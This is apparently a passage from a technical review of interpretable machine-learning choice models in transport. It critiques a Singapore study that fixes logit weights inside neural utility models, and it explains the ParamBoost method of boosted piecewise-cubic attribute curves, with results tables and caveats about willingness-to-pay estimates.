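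Their data came from fare cards used on Singapore's buses and trains, covering about 4.5 million journeys on one day in 2018. The four attributes of interest were travel time, fare, walking time and number of transfers, and the other inputs included land use around the stations. The researchers tried two versions of $h$, one with squares and products of the inputs and one with a transformer, the type of network used in language models.

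| Model | Accuracy | Log loss | Fare weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 75.2% | 0.781 | −1 (fixed) |
| Squares and products, unrestricted | 78.7% | 0.675 | +0.28 |
| Squares and products, logit weights fixed | 77.8% | 0.707 | −1 (fixed) |
| Transformer, unrestricted | 83.6% | 0.496 | −0.09 |
| Transformer, logit weights fixed | 82.9% | 0.524 | −1 (fixed) |

Fixing the weights lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in both versions and raised log loss by about 0.03. The transformer kept most of its lead over the logit.

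But the fixed weights are less informative than they look. All four attributes enter as logarithms, so the value of a minute is (time weight / journey time) ÷ (fare weight / fare). With a time weight of −2.45 and a fare weight of −1, time on a 30-minute journey that costs S$1.50 is worth about S$7.40 an hour. The researchers set the fare weight themselves and did not estimate it. Analysts often fix the price weight at −1 to read the other weights as amounts of money, but they then have to estimate the scale of the noise. Here that scale appears to be fixed too, since the paper lists only three estimated weights. If so, the researchers assumed how much fares matter instead of estimating it.

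A fixed weight also doesn't guarantee the slope. In the restricted model with squares and products, utility still rose with walking time for walks under 15 minutes. This model has 372 fewer weights than the unrestricted one, exactly the number of products between the four main attributes and the other 93 inputs, so it still has the squares and products of the four attributes themselves. These can reverse the slope that the fixed weight implies. In the restricted transformer, the four attributes bypass the network, so their slopes are the logit's by construction.

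A network can learn a wrong sign even when training succeeds. Oon and colleagues suggest that passengers accept longer walks to reach a train station instead of using a nearby bus stop. If so, the network correctly learned that routes with longer walks are popular, but passengers choose them for the train. A conjoint survey could vary walking distance and transport mode separately.

Fixing the weights also preserves any bias they had in the original logit. In the L-MNL simulation, the weights from the logit without the interaction were off by 27% on average, and a second step that held them fixed could not have corrected them.

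### One curve for each attribute: ParamBoost

The most tightly controlled of these models does without a neural network. Salvadé and Hillel (2026), in *ParamBoost*, give each attribute its own curve and add the curves up:

$$V_i = \beta_{0} + \sum_k f_{ik}(x_k), \qquad f_{ik}(x_k) = \sum_{b}\sum_{d=0}^{3}\theta_{ikbd}\,x_{kb}^{\,d}$$

The model divides the range of attribute $k$ into intervals $b$, and $x_{kb}$ measures how far the attribute's value extends into each interval. The curve is then a chain of cubic pieces, with powers $d$ from 0 to 3. Training builds it up by boosting:

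1. For every attribute, power and possible boundary, calculate how much the loss would fall if the coefficients on each side of the boundary changed by the best amount for that side.
2. Pick the change that reduces the loss most and apply a tenth of it.
3. Repeat until the loss on separate validation data has not improved for 100 rounds.

To make the curve smooth, the software restricts which powers can change at a boundary. Suppose it adds a multiple of $(p-30)^3$ to the price curve above £30,000. This term has zero value, slope and curvature at £30,000, so the two pieces join without a visible kink. The smoothest version therefore lets only the cubic coefficients differ between intervals. The analyst can also require that a curve always rises or always falls, and that it bends in only one direction. The software then makes only updates that satisfy these rules.

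Salvadé and Hillel added the restrictions one at a time on the London travel data:

| Restrictions | Log loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6734 |
| Smooth curves | 0.6749 |
| Also: each mode's time and cost affect only that mode | 0.6744 |
| Also: utility falls with time and cost | 0.6792 |
| Also: curves bend in one direction | 0.6757 |

All the restrictions together raised the loss by 0.0023. A plain logistic regression had a loss of 0.731, so the restricted model kept about 96% of the unrestricted model's improvement over it. Adding the last restriction lowered the loss, which suggests that it reduced overfitting. But the researchers chose the direction of bending for bus and rail times after finding that their first assumption did not suit the data, so this restriction did not come purely from prior knowledge.

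With smooth curves, willingness to pay is the ratio of two known slopes, and neither can have the wrong sign. The ratio can still be unusable if the price curve goes flat. In a later test on a small Swiss survey, Salvadé and Hillel found that most of their cost curves dropped sharply and then levelled off. On the flat part, an extra franc hardly reduces utility, so the implied value of time becomes enormous.

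The margins of error also need caution, because Salvadé and Hillel calculate them as if the coefficient estimates were independent. The linear, squared and cubic terms for one price range are closely related, and ignoring this makes each coefficient's standard error too small.

ParamBoost also leaves out interactions between attributes. Salvadé and Hillel say their framework can learn interactions between two attributes and still show them clearly, but only in a version whose curves are step functions. These curves are flat between steps, so the price slope is zero almost everywhere and can't be used to calculate willingness to pay.
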